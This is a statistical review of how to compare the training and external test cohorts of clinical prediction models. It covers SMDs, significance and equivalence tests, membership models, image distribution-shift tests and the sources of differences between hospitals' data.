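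Authors can misuse an SMD as easily as a P value. *A nomogram prediction model for 30-day mortality risk* compares 312 stroke patients with 134 others and describes all the key SMDs as below 0.1, although its table lists 0.163 for BMI and 0.119 for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The study treats the close match as support for the model's transportability, but a good result in closely matched patients is evidence of reproducibility instead. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based prediction model for anemia risk* uses SMDs better. Its model did worse in 337 external patients than in 930 internal ones, and the researchers looked for differences that might explain this. They found SMDs of 0.84 for lymphocyte count, 0.42 for the clotting protein fibrinogen and 0.29 for sex.

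### How large an SMD chance can produce

Two samples from the same population will rarely have an SMD of exactly zero. When the true difference is zero, the variance of the SMD is (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂), and in 95% of samples the SMD will lie within 1.96 × √((n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂)) of zero.

| Cohort sizes | Range for 95% of samples | Probability of an SMD beyond 0.1 in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 112 and 33 | ±0.39 | 61% |
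| 100 and 100 | ±0.28 | 48% |
| 1,000 and 100 | ±0.21 | 34% |
| 500 and 500 | ±0.12 | 11% |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | ±0.06 | 0.2% |

The size of the smaller cohort largely determines the range. With 100 patients in each cohort, the range is ±0.28, and adding 900 training patients narrows it only to ±0.21. By this standard, the SMDs in the anaemia study are far too large to be due to chance, because the range for 930 and 337 patients is about ±0.12. The SMD of 0.38 for sex in the intensive-care study falls just inside its range of ±0.39. If researchers compared five unrelated covariates in cohorts of 112 and 33 patients from a single population, at least one SMD would exceed 0.1 about 99% of the time.

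Hripcsak, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Covariate Balance With Small Sample Sizes*, showed how serious this problem is for studies that compare treatments. In the 2024 preprint, they calculated that with 250 patients in two equal groups, the 0.1 rule rejects about 90% of studies that check five covariates, even when all five are perfectly balanced in the underlying population. With 1,000 patients, it takes 20 such covariates to reach that rate. They proposed rejecting a study only if at least one SMD is significantly greater than 0.1 after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of covariates tested.

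They tried this on simulated studies of 250 to 4,000 patients with 1,000 covariates each. The ordinary 0.1 rule rejected every study with fewer than 4,000 patients, even when the simulation contained no confounding. With the new test, an average of 5.4% of studies found a treatment effect that did not exist, close to the intended 5%. The rate reached 14% when confounding was strong enough to distort the result but too weak for the test to detect. On real records with 98,681 covariates, the ordinary rule again rejected all the small studies, while the new test kept most of those in which matching or stratification had dealt with the confounding.

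Others have found the same problem with the ordinary 0.1 rule. In *Evaluating the performance of Austin's standardized difference heuristic in observational cohort studies*, Conover, Shoaibi and colleagues drew smaller and smaller samples from insurance records of patients taking blood-pressure drugs. In the smallest samples, matched groups failed the rule even though the bias in the estimated effects had hardly changed. In *Evaluating large-scale propensity score adjustment when sample size is small*, the largest SMD always exceeded 0.1 at sites with 4,000 patients or fewer.

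The new test needs care when it is used to compare training and test cohorts. For sex in the intensive-care study, the SMD exceeds 0.1 by 0.28, or 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant even before the Bonferroni correction. The cohorts would therefore pass, but only because the test did not find significant evidence of an imbalance above 0.1. Concluding that they match would repeat the original mistake, with 0.1 in place of zero. Hripcsak and colleagues justify leniency towards small studies by arguing that their estimates of a treatment effect are imprecise anyway, so a little confounding rarely changes the conclusion. That leniency doesn't help a reader of an external test, who wants to know which patients the model was tested on.

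### The case against testing in randomised trials

Trial statisticians have objected to significance tests in baseline tables for decades. In a properly randomised trial, chance alone determines who gets which treatment. Any difference between the groups before treatment is therefore already known to be due to chance, yet the test calculates how easily chance could have produced it. Altman called this "clearly absurd" in 1985, in a passage quoted in *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*. CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials, advises against the tests because they are "superfluous and can mislead", according to *Testing for baseline differences in randomized controlled trials*.

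Many researchers still test for baseline differences. In *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy*, De Cassai, Dost and colleagues (2025) found such tests in 48% of 2,453 trials in anaesthesia and pain medicine. Of the 11,516 variables tested, 3.7% differed significantly. In *Prevalence and implications of significance testing for baseline covariate imbalance*, Sherry, Msaouel and colleagues (2023) found them in 25% of 765 cancer trials, with about 3% of comparisons significant. If the null hypothesis is true, about 5% should be significant. De Cassai and colleagues suspect that some researchers left out significant results to avoid drawing attention to them.

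Altman's objection doesn't apply to two hospitals, because nobody assigned their patients at random. Referral patterns, local populations and admission rules all differ, so the null hypothesis that the hospitals have exactly the same mean age or the same share of men is almost certainly false. Testing it is uninformative because the researchers already know that the populations differ, which is the opposite of the problem in a trial. The P value mostly reflects whether they had enough patients to detect the difference, so a non-significant result probably means that the test missed it.

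Multiple testing also causes a different problem here than in a trial. In a trial table with 20 independent rows, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Between two hospitals, hardly any of the null hypotheses are true, so false alarms are rare and the main danger is missing a difference. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, increases that danger. For the five rows in the intensive-care study, it would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, so a larger difference could pass as a match. Researchers who run an external test are often tempted to claim similarity too easily, and the correction does not guard against that.

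Another objection to significance tests in trials applies fully to comparing cohorts. The tests do not measure a difference's importance, which depends on how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome. De Cassai and colleagues give the example of a stroke trial with 30% diabetics in one group and 15% in the other. The difference might not be significant, but diabetes is a major risk factor for stroke, so it could affect the result. *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials* makes a similar point about pain scores recorded before treatment.

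Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, also criticised significance tests of balance in matched studies. Hripcsak and colleagues summarise their argument as saying that balance is a property of the patients in the study, so no inference about a wider population is needed. This is partly true of external tests. If 76% of the test patients were men, the model's performance figures describe a group that was 76% men, whether or not that percentage arose by chance. A standard error is relevant to whether future patients at the hospital will be like those tested, or whether the two hospitals serve different populations.

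### The best case for testing

*The essential role of balance tests in propensity‐matched observational studies* (Hansen, 2008) defends balance tests against these criticisms. Hansen agrees with Austin that authors should report the size of each difference, but disagrees that they should avoid testing it. Austin had reviewed 47 matched studies and judged that only 2 reported balance properly. Hansen points out that another 33 failed because they had used tests. Hansen argues that successful matching should produce groups like those in a randomised trial, so it makes sense to ask whether the remaining differences are larger than randomisation would have left.

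That argument works when researchers have actually claimed that a split was random, as in the ultrasound study. Bana and colleagues describe the division of their 70,597 scans as random, yet hospital inpatients accounted for 12% of the development group and 34% of the test group. In a simple random split this large, the two percentages would usually be within about 0.6 points of each other. All 15 characteristics in the table differed significantly, when only about one in 20 should in a random split. The P values are therefore enough to show that the groups cannot have come from a simple random split. If the scans were split by date, for example, the test would be closer to a temporal test than to an internal one.

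Baseline P values can also reveal errors or fabricated data. In genuine trials they are spread fairly evenly between zero and one, apart from distortions caused by rounding and related variables. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compares the baseline P values of suspect trials with those of a large set of genuine trials. De Cassai and colleagues accept this use but think it belongs in internal checks and editorial review rather than in the published table.

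Hansen and Bowers (2008), in *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies*, considered whether to replace many separate tests with one omnibus test of whether the groups differ on all the covariates taken together. A single test avoids having to interpret a mixture of significant and non-significant results. When they applied randomisation-based tests to two published studies, one clinical and one on voting, the results suggested reversing the original conclusions about balance. For two hospitals, the null hypothesis of an omnibus test is still almost certainly false, so a measure of how far the cohorts differ is more useful. A membership model, which predicts which cohort each patient came from, provides one.

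A defender of testing could also raise the significance threshold. *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance When Designing and Analyzing Matched Datasets* (2018) cites a recommendation to use 0.15, because missing an imbalance is worse than raising a false alarm. The difference in sex between the cohorts of 112 and 33 patients had a P value of 0.101, so it would have been significant at that threshold. Whether those cohorts count as "homogeneous" therefore depends on the threshold, and the researchers could reasonably have chosen a different one.

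### Unequal spread and missing values

The SMD, like the t-test, can miss a difference in spread between cohorts with equal averages. In *Evaluation of coronary heart disease risk prediction*, Xiong, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on general-population data from the American Framingham Heart Study and tested it on 200 heart-surgery patients in China. Mean systolic blood pressure was 133.51 in the training set and 133.52 in the external cohort, which gives an SMD below 0.001 and a t-test P value above 0.99.

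But the standard deviations were 21.17 and 18.95, so the variance was 25% larger in the training set. If the readings followed a bell curve, 1.4% of the training set and 0.7% of the external cohort would be above 180, a dangerously high level. Dividing one variance by the other is a simple check, and a ratio near 1 means similar spread. (The training figures here include artificial patients that the researchers generated to even out the numbers with and without heart disease, which may have affected the spread.)

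Although their blood pressures were identical, the two cohorts differed in age and treatment. The external patients were on average 16 years older (an SMD of 1.7), and 13% took drugs to lower their blood pressure, compared with 4% of the training set. A pressure of 133 may not carry the same risk in a treated patient of 66 as in an untreated patient of 50. Comparing the cohorts one covariate at a time cannot detect a difference in how covariates combine.

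Missing values are another weakness of the table. In the intensive-care study, mean BMI was 23.3 in the development cohort and 22.5 in the test cohort, with a P value of 0.298. But Pang and colleagues had BMI for only 69 of the 112 development patients and 28 of the 33 test patients. The SMD of 0.23 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, which assumes that patients with a recorded BMI resemble those without one. The two groups may differ if the sickest patients were the hardest to weigh.

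The cohorts also differ in their share of missing values, 38% against 15%. The SMD for this difference is 0.54, larger than the SMD for sex, and a chi-squared test with continuity correction gives a P value of about 0.02. The researchers put the counts in a note under the table and did not test them. The gap suggests that the unit changed how it recorded weight or height, or that it admitted different patients. A separate row for missingness would alert readers to such changes.

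### Testing for similarity

*The Power of Prognosis* (2022) points out that balance tests are often too weak to detect real differences, and that failing to reject a null hypothesis is not the same as accepting it. Researchers who want to claim that two cohorts are similar need a test that can support the claim, such as an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the cohorts differ by at least some margin, and the researchers have to find enough evidence to reject it. With few patients they will fail, so a small sample size alone can no longer produce a finding of similarity.

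The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, both of which must be significant. For a margin of 0.1, one tests whether the SMD is below 0.1 and the other whether it is above −0.1. As *Replication of "null results"* (2023) explains, this is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test uses the 5% level.

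In the ultrasound study, BMI easily passes the equivalence test, with an SMD of 0.05 (90% interval 0.04 to 0.06). The two groups differ significantly in BMI and are also equivalent, because the difference is real but very small. Age fails the test because its SMD of 0.40 is far outside the margin.

The intensive-care study was too small to pass, whatever its patients were like. With 112 and 33 patients, the 90% interval extends about 0.33 on either side of the estimate, so it would have gone beyond both the ±0.1 margin and the looser ±0.25 margin even if the share of men had been identical. Passing at ±0.1 requires at least 542 patients in each cohort, even if the observed difference is exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when the populations are identical, researchers need about 1,700 patients in each cohort. Few external tests of deep-learning models are that large, so most cannot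 establish a close match on even one covariate.

Researchers should use their judgement to set the margin before looking at the data, and should make it narrower for a covariate that strongly affects the outcome or the model's accuracy. Equivalence tests also share a limitation with ordinary ones. *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance* notes that the version Hartman and Hidalgo proposed in 2018 tests each covariate separately, and that it is unclear how to extend it to measures that combine all the covariates.

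A confidence interval lets authors report a difference without declaring whether the cohorts match. If the intensive-care table had reported an SMD of 0.38 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.77, readers would have seen that they could not tell from the study whether the share of men had changed. When the sample is large, the absolute difference may be enough. Yilamu and colleagues found a significant age difference between their training and external cohorts, but they judged it by its size and called it modest. An equivalence test is worth doing mainly when authors want to claim reproducibility rather than transportability.

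## How can all the variables be compared at once?

Two cohorts can match on every row of a comparison table and still contain very different patients. Suppose each cohort has 100 patients, of whom 50 are over 70 and 50 have diabetes.

| Patients | Training cohort | External cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70, with diabetes | 40 | 10 |
| Over 70, without diabetes | 10 | 40 |
| 70 or younger, with diabetes | 10 | 40 |
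| 70 or younger, without diabetes | 40 | 10 |

The SMDs for age group and diabetes are both zero, but the training cohort has four times as many elderly diabetics. If 40% of elderly diabetics have a heart attack within ten years and 10% of everyone else does, we should expect 22 heart attacks in the training cohort and 13 in the external one.

Researchers can compare two characteristics at once by counting the patients in each combination, but ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, most of which will be empty in a cohort of a few hundred patients.

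### The membership model

Debray and colleagues proposed measuring the overall difference with a membership model, which predicts the cohort that each patient came from:

1. Pool the patients from both cohorts and label each one, with 1 for the training cohort and 0 for the external cohort.
2. Fit a model that predicts this label. Debray and colleagues used logistic regression and included at least the outcome and all the predictors in the original clinical model.
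3. Calculate the AUC of the membership model, preferably by cross-validation, so that each patient's score comes from a model fitted without them.

An AUC of 0.5 means the model distinguishes the cohorts no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them completely. The predicted probability of belonging to the training cohort is a propensity score, with cohort membership in place of treatment.

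If the cohorts differ in only one measurement, which follows a bell curve with the same spread in both, the AUC can be calculated from the more familiar SMD. It equals Φ(SMD / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. SMDs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 then correspond to AUCs of 0.53, 0.64 and 0.71.

A membership model detects differences in combinations of variables only if it can represent them. In the diabetes example, a logistic regression with separate terms for age group and diabetes has an AUC of 0.5, because neither characteristic is informative alone. Adding an interaction term, which equals 1 only for elderly diabetics, raises the AUC to 0.80.

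Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, showed the same thing by simulation. They generated two groups of 100 with three measurements each. Every measurement had the same distribution in both groups, but the three were correlated in only one group. Logistic regression could distinguish the groups only when it included two-way interactions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, could also distinguish them. They then reanalysed a study that had matched bombed and unbombed Chechen villages almost perfectly on each covariate. Their test clearly rejected the claim that the two groups were alike.

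### Comparing the predicted risks

Debray and colleagues' other method uses the clinical model's own predictions. Their example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. It is a logistic regression, which adds up points for each characteristic to give a total called the linear predictor:

−5.02 + 0.71 × male + 0.76 × oral contraceptive + 0.50 × cancer + 0.42 × recent surgery + 0.67 × no leg injury + 0.53 × distended veins + 1.15 × swollen calf + 2.43 × abnormal D-dimer

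Each characteristic counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−linear predictor)). A man with a swollen calf, an abnormal D-dimer (a blood test for fragments of clots) and no leg injury has a linear predictor of −0.06, which gives a probability of 49%. If his D-dimer were normal, his linear predictor would be −2.49 and his probability 8%.

Researchers calculate the linear predictor for every patient and compare its mean and standard deviation between the cohorts. A lower mean indicates lower predicted risk. A larger standard deviation indicates a wider range of predicted risks, which usually makes patients easier to rank correctly and so raises the AUC. The method also works for a neural network, because log(p / (1 − p)) converts any predicted probability p to the same log-odds scale.

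This comparison reflects only differences that affect the clinical model's predictions, whereas a membership model reflects every difference in the variables it includes, even those with little weight in the clinical model.

### The thrombosis example

Debray and colleagues built the model on 1,295 primary-care patients and tested it on three external cohorts, labelled A, B and C in the table below. They reported the mean linear predictor for the training cohort and cohort A. The means for B and C can be calculated from the published percentages, because the linear predictor is a sum, so its mean equals the sum of the means of its terms.

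| | Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Thrombosis | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Abnormal D-dimer | 69% | 72% | 46% | 52% |
| Swollen calf | 43% | 41% | 30% | 24% |
| Cancer | 6% | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Membership AUC | | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mean linear predictor | −1.75 | −1.72 | −2.67 | −2.41 |
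| Model's AUC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Calibration-in-the-large is the amount to add to every linear predictor so that the average prediction matches the observed frequency. It is negative when the model overestimates risk. The calibration slope is 1 when the predictions are spread out correctly, below 1 when they are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close together.

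Cohort A was hard to tell apart from the training cohort. Its membership AUC was 0.56 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.59), and the standard deviation of the linear predictor was almost the same, at 1.45 against 1.47. The model ranked these patients only slightly less well than the training patients, but it clearly overestimated their risk. A calibration-in-the-large of −0.52 means a patient whose predicted risk was 20% had an actual risk of about 13%.

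The membership model included the outcome but gave little sign of this problem. Thrombosis was present in 22% of one cohort and 16% of the other, and a membership model using only that difference would have an AUC of 0.53. A difference this small barely helps to identify a patient's cohort, but it can still make the predicted probabilities inaccurate. Readers should therefore check the outcome row separately, even when the membership AUC is close to 0.5.

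Cohorts B and C were much easier to distinguish from the training cohort, and the model's AUC was higher in both. Debray and colleagues had expected the higher AUC because the linear predictor was more spread out. D-dimer, the strongest predictor, probably explains part of the increase. It was abnormal in 69% of the training patients but in about half of those in B and C, and a yes-or-no predictor varies most when it is positive in half the patients.

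In cohort C, which came from secondary care, the predictors also seem to have worked differently. When Debray and colleagues refitted the model to this cohort, the coefficient for D-dimer rose from 2.43 to 2.96 and the one for a swollen calf from 1.15 to 1.42. The original model underestimated risk in the cohort, where a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 32%. They suggest that predictors missing from the model might explain this, because they could have affected the baseline risk.

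A high membership AUC therefore indicates that the external test was demanding, but it is no reason to expect poor performance. The model's own results show how well it performed. For cohort A, which tested reproducibility, Debray and colleagues concluded that the model needed only a new intercept. They judged its transportability to B and C reasonable, but recommended adjusting both the intercept and the slope for C.

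*Pitfalls of single-study external validation* also takes this approach. It interprets the two AUCs together, so high values for both mean the model discriminated well in patients who were really different. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* also uses a membership model, which includes the outcomes, gender and all the predictors, to judge how closely its two samples are related.

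### Overfitting and unavailable training data

A membership model with many terms can show differences that do not exist. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov used records of 1,003 defendants in drug cases whom a court had assigned to nine groups of judges. They shuffled the group labels, so that any remaining difference was due to chance, and applied a standard significance test to a logistic regression. With 22 coefficients, the test gave a false alarm in 5% to 7% of shuffles, close to the intended 5%. With 206 coefficients, including all the two-way interactions, the rate was about 35%.

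Their solution is a permutation test. It fits the classifier to the real labels, then refits it many times to shuffled labels. The P value is the share of shuffles in which the classifier does at least as well as with the real labels. Overfitting improves the results on shuffled data too, so it no longer produces false alarms. For one group of judges, the standard test with interactions gave a P value of 0.007, while the permutation test gave 0.24.

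Cross-validation also removes the bias from overfitting, but AUCs from small cohorts are still imprecise. With 112 and 33 patients, as in the intensive-care study of blood filtration, a cross-validated AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 would be compatible with identical populations. The AUC with a confidence interval is more informative than a permutation P value, because P values depend heavily on the number of patients.

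The most serious practical obstacle is that a membership model normally requires individual records from the training cohort, and a team testing someone else's model often has only the published averages. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor. If developers also publish the predictors' means and covariances, others can estimate a membership model without the records. If the covariances are missing, researchers can use those from the external cohort, but this assumes that the predictors vary together in the same way in both cohorts, which would hide the entire difference in the diabetes example.

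### Two-sample tests on images

A 512-by-512 retinal photograph has more than 260,000 pixels, and comparing them one at a time would reveal little. Researchers instead pass each image through a neural network and compare the features, which are perhaps several hundred numbers that the network calculates before producing its final output. They can also compare the final outputs. Three kinds of test are common for these comparisons.

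**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the similarity of images within each cohort with their similarity across cohorts. A formula called a kernel gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, which falls as their features get further apart. Then

MMD² = average similarity within cohort 1 + average similarity within cohort 2 − 2 × average similarity between cohorts

If the average similarity between patients is 0.6 within each cohort and 0.5 across the two cohorts, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. MMD² is close to zero if both cohorts come from the same population. Recalculating it after shuffling the cohort labels many times shows how large a value chance could produce.

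**Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests** compare the distributions of the model's predicted probabilities in the two cohorts, much as Debray and colleagues compared linear predictors. If the model has several outputs, researchers test each one and apply a Bonferroni correction.

**Classifier tests** are membership models for images. Researchers train a network on part of the data to tell which cohort an image came from, then test whether it does better than chance on the rest.

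In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared all three on 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They created artificial shifts, for example by taking one sample from all the patients and the other only from women, and counted how often each test detected the shift. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images to compare output tests with MMD on features from several networks.

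| Study and images | Shift | Test | Sample | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, retina | Only images of lower quality | Classifier | 1,000 training and 100 test images per cohort | 81% |
| Koch and colleagues, retina | Only women | Classifier | 1,000 training and 500 test images per cohort | 4% |
| Koch and colleagues, retina | Only women | Classifier | 30,000 training and 500 test images per cohort | 79% |
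| Roschewitz and colleagues, chest X-ray | Different share of women | MMD on features | 250 external images | 85% on average |
| Roschewitz and colleagues, chest X-ray | Different share of women | Outputs | Up to 1,000 external images | Under 5% |
| Roschewitz and colleagues, mammogram | Different mix of scanners | MMD on features | 250 external examinations | At least 80% |
| Roschewitz and colleagues, mammogram | Different mix of scanners | Outputs | 250 external examinations | 25% |

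All these tests give a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 4% means the test was useless for that shift. The sample size needed depends on how visible the difference is. Doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and even the classifier needed tens of thousands of images to do so reliably. With chest X-rays, 250 external images were usually enough.

The choice of features also matters. The 85% in the table comes from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without diagnostic labels. Features from the diagnostic network itself did worse, probably because it had learned to keep mainly what was relevant to the diagnosis. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, so researchers may not need to train a network specially.

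The two studies disagree somewhat about the best test. Koch and colleagues found classifier tests clearly better than MMD, but they used a version of MMD that has to learn its own kernel. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test classifiers, because they would have had to train another network for each new cohort. This extra training is less of an obstacle for a one-off comparison in an external test than for a hospital that checks its images every week.

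Sample size also affected the results in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), which used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The researchers artificially increased the proportion of men in one set of images and tested for a difference. With 500 images per set, the P value never fell below 0.1, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. Their test also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those over 65 only once it reached 30%, a difference they could not explain.

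### Identifying the type of shift

Detecting a difference between images does not reveal whether the patients, the equipment or the frequency of disease caused it. Roschewitz and colleagues published a method at the MICCAI 2025 imaging conference intended to distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift, in which they include acquisition shift. It relies on output tests being better at detecting changes in prevalence and feature tests being better at detecting changes in the appearance of images.

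The method first tests whether the features and the outputs differ between the cohorts. If either does, it estimates how common the disease is in the new cohort from the diagnostic model's outputs, without using any diagnoses. It then resamples the original images to match that frequency and repeats the tests. If the features no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, there must be a covariate shift, and the method also checks the outputs. If resampling has removed a difference in the outputs, it concludes that both prevalence and covariate shift are present.

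With 500 external images, it correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time. It identified acquisition shifts 89% of the time on average, using 500 images or 250 mammography examinations. Mixtures were harder to identify. Accuracy averaged 85% even with 1,000 images, and ranged from 75% for one set of chest X-rays to 100% for retinal images.

These figures come from shifts the researchers created by resampling known datasets, so nearly every shift fit one of the method's two categories. Two real hospitals may differ in several ways at once, including some that fit neither category. The method also cannot separate a change of scanner from a change in the patients' age or sex, so researchers still need the comparison table and a record of the equipment.

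### Differences that do not affect the model

Image tests often detect differences that don't worsen the model's performance. When COVID-19 reached the Canadian hospitals, a test combining image features and model outputs detected the change, but the average AUC across 14 X-ray findings stayed roughly the same.

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a network that detects breast cancer spread in small patches of tissue from five hospitals. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same make of scanner. The other two hospitals each used a different make. By MMD, the images from each of these two were about 25 times as far from the reference as a random sample of the reference images was, and a simple classifier could easily tell either set from the reference. The network's AUC fell by about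 0.25 at one of the two hospitals. It rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other, even though that hospital's images were about twice as far from the reference as the first hospital's by another measure, the Mahalanobis distance.

Guan and Zhou suggest monitoring the network's confidence instead, measured as the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5. Confidence fell at the hospital where the AUC fell and rose at the other. The result was stable across 20 batches of images from each hospital, but this doesn't show that it would hold at a third. A network can also have high confidence in predictions that are wrong.

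Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, explained why a detectable difference may be harmless. The last layer of a typical network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an output equals twice feature 1 minus feature 2. Raising feature 1 by one and feature 2 by two changes the features but not the output. Badea and colleagues changed the 1,024 features of two chest X-ray networks in this way, keeping all 18 outputs the same. An MMD test on the features detected a difference in all six trials, while the same test on the outputs detected no difference in any of them.

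They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or changing the contrast. The feature test flagged 97% of these changes and the output test 52%. Changes in the average output best predicted the rise in the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes), while MMD on the features best predicted the fall in AUC. The two networks were fairly weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but results from two better ones confirmed that features can change detectably without changing the outputs.

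In those two networks, Badea and colleagues also added the same amount to every patient's output, which leaves the AUC unchanged but worsens calibration. The output test detected all of the larger changes, while the feature test detected none.

None of these image tests uses patients' actual outcomes, so they cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the images unchanged, such as two hospitals labelling the same scans differently. Researchers running an external test have the outcomes and can include them in a membership model alongside the image features. To detect such labelling differences, the model also needs interactions between the outcome and the features, because the overall share of positive labels may be the same at both hospitals.

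## How do different hospitals produce different data?

Hospitals differ in which patients reach them, how staff define and measure variables, how doctors treat disease and how technicians make images. A table of age, sex and biomarker status can show some of the differences in patients, but almost none of the differences in equipment.

### Referral and local disease frequency

Patients usually reach a specialist hospital because another doctor already suspects something serious, so serious disease is more common there. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with data on ovarian tumours. At oncology referral centres 43% of the tumours were malignant, compared with 17% at general hospitals, but the mean ages were similar, at 49 and 47. The standardised mean difference (SMD) for age is about 0.1, so a table limited to demographics would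 make the two groups look alike. The blood marker CA125 shows the difference more clearly, with an SMD of about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. A model built on referral patients predicted 3,126 cancers in a simulated general-hospital cohort that had 1,629.

Referral can also change how predictors relate to the disease. Age and CA125 had slightly weaker effects at the referral centres, and Wynants and colleagues suggest that specialists may see more puzzling cases, such as young people with cancer. Selection alone can therefore produce what looks like a concept shift.

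Hospitals with similar admission criteria can still have different patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. Patients' mean age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres, and both age and tumour size differed even among the Italian oncology centres.

Disease frequency can vary far more than age. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were older, with a mean age of 63 against 47 at the NIH, but age can hardly explain a nearly thirtyfold difference. About 80% of Mount Sinai's X-rays with a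 recorded machine type came from portable machines, which staff often use for patients too ill to move.

The labels also came from different methods. Curators labelled the Indiana reports by hand, a rule-based program labelled the NIH reports, and a statistical model trained on 405 reports labelled those from Mount Sinai. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore come from the labelling, which readers couldn't tell from the percentages alone.

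### Measurement, outcome definitions and treatment

A biomarker row depends on the laboratory as well as the patients. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* points out that two settings may use different cut-offs or tests from different manufacturers. Suppose two hospitals have identical sets of tumours, where 60% of tumours have more than 15% of their cells dividing and 45% have more than 25%. If one hospital calls a tumour "high" above 15% and the other above 25%, the table will list 60% and 45% as high. If the second hospital's tumours were faster-growing, the two cut-offs could produce equal percentages and hide the difference. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that differences in measurement between settings substantially affected how well prognostic models performed.

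Even a simple question to the patient can produce different data. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,407 patients whom 40 clinicians had examined at 19 hospitals. The recorded use of hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, and differences between clinicians accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Clinicians with high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians did not all agree on what counted as hormonal therapy. Asking more carefully at the external hospital does not guarantee better predictions, because a model trained on noisy readings gives them little weight, which will be too little for precise readings.

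Outcome labels also vary, because staff detect and judge conditions differently. Across 27 studies of delirium models, staff used at least ten ways of detecting delirium, and some checked patients more than once a day, so the recorded incidence varied widely. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52.

Treatment also affects prognostic data, because good care can prevent the outcome that the model predicts. EuroSCORE, a model for death after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% for British and Irish patients at the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, and 7.6% at the end. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The researchers thought that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare might have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients. Two hospitals could differ this much in the same year, and a table of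 patient characteristics would then lead readers to expect higher mortality at the hospital where it was lower.

| Source of difference | Usual kind of shift | What a table of age, sex and biomarker status reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Referral and eligibility | Covariate shift, often with prevalence shift | Part of it, if the selection affects a listed characteristic |
| Local disease frequency | Prevalence shift | Nothing, unless the biomarker is the outcome or the table has a row for the outcome |
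| Biomarker assays and cut-offs | Concept shift, since the same recorded value means something different | Sometimes a difference, which looks like a difference in patients |
| Outcome definition and follow-up | Concept shift | Nothing. An outcome row may differ but cannot show why |
| Treatment | Concept shift, for a prognosis | Nothing |
| Scanners, staining and imaging protocols | Acquisition shift | Nothing |

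An outcome row can also hint at patient differences that the table does not list. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that outcomes depend partly on characteristics the model leaves out, so centres with very different outcome rates may also differ in case mix.

### Scanner signatures in matched patients

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, gave an early demonstration of how much two cohorts can differ even when a table shows them as balanced. They used brain scans of 592 people, half from Cam-CAN, a Cambridge study of ageing, and half from UK Biobank. They matched the two halves for age, and each included 146 women. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners of different models, with very similar settings. All the participants should have been healthy. Glocker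 and colleagues called this "somewhat" of a best case, since pooled data from different hospitals usually differ much more.

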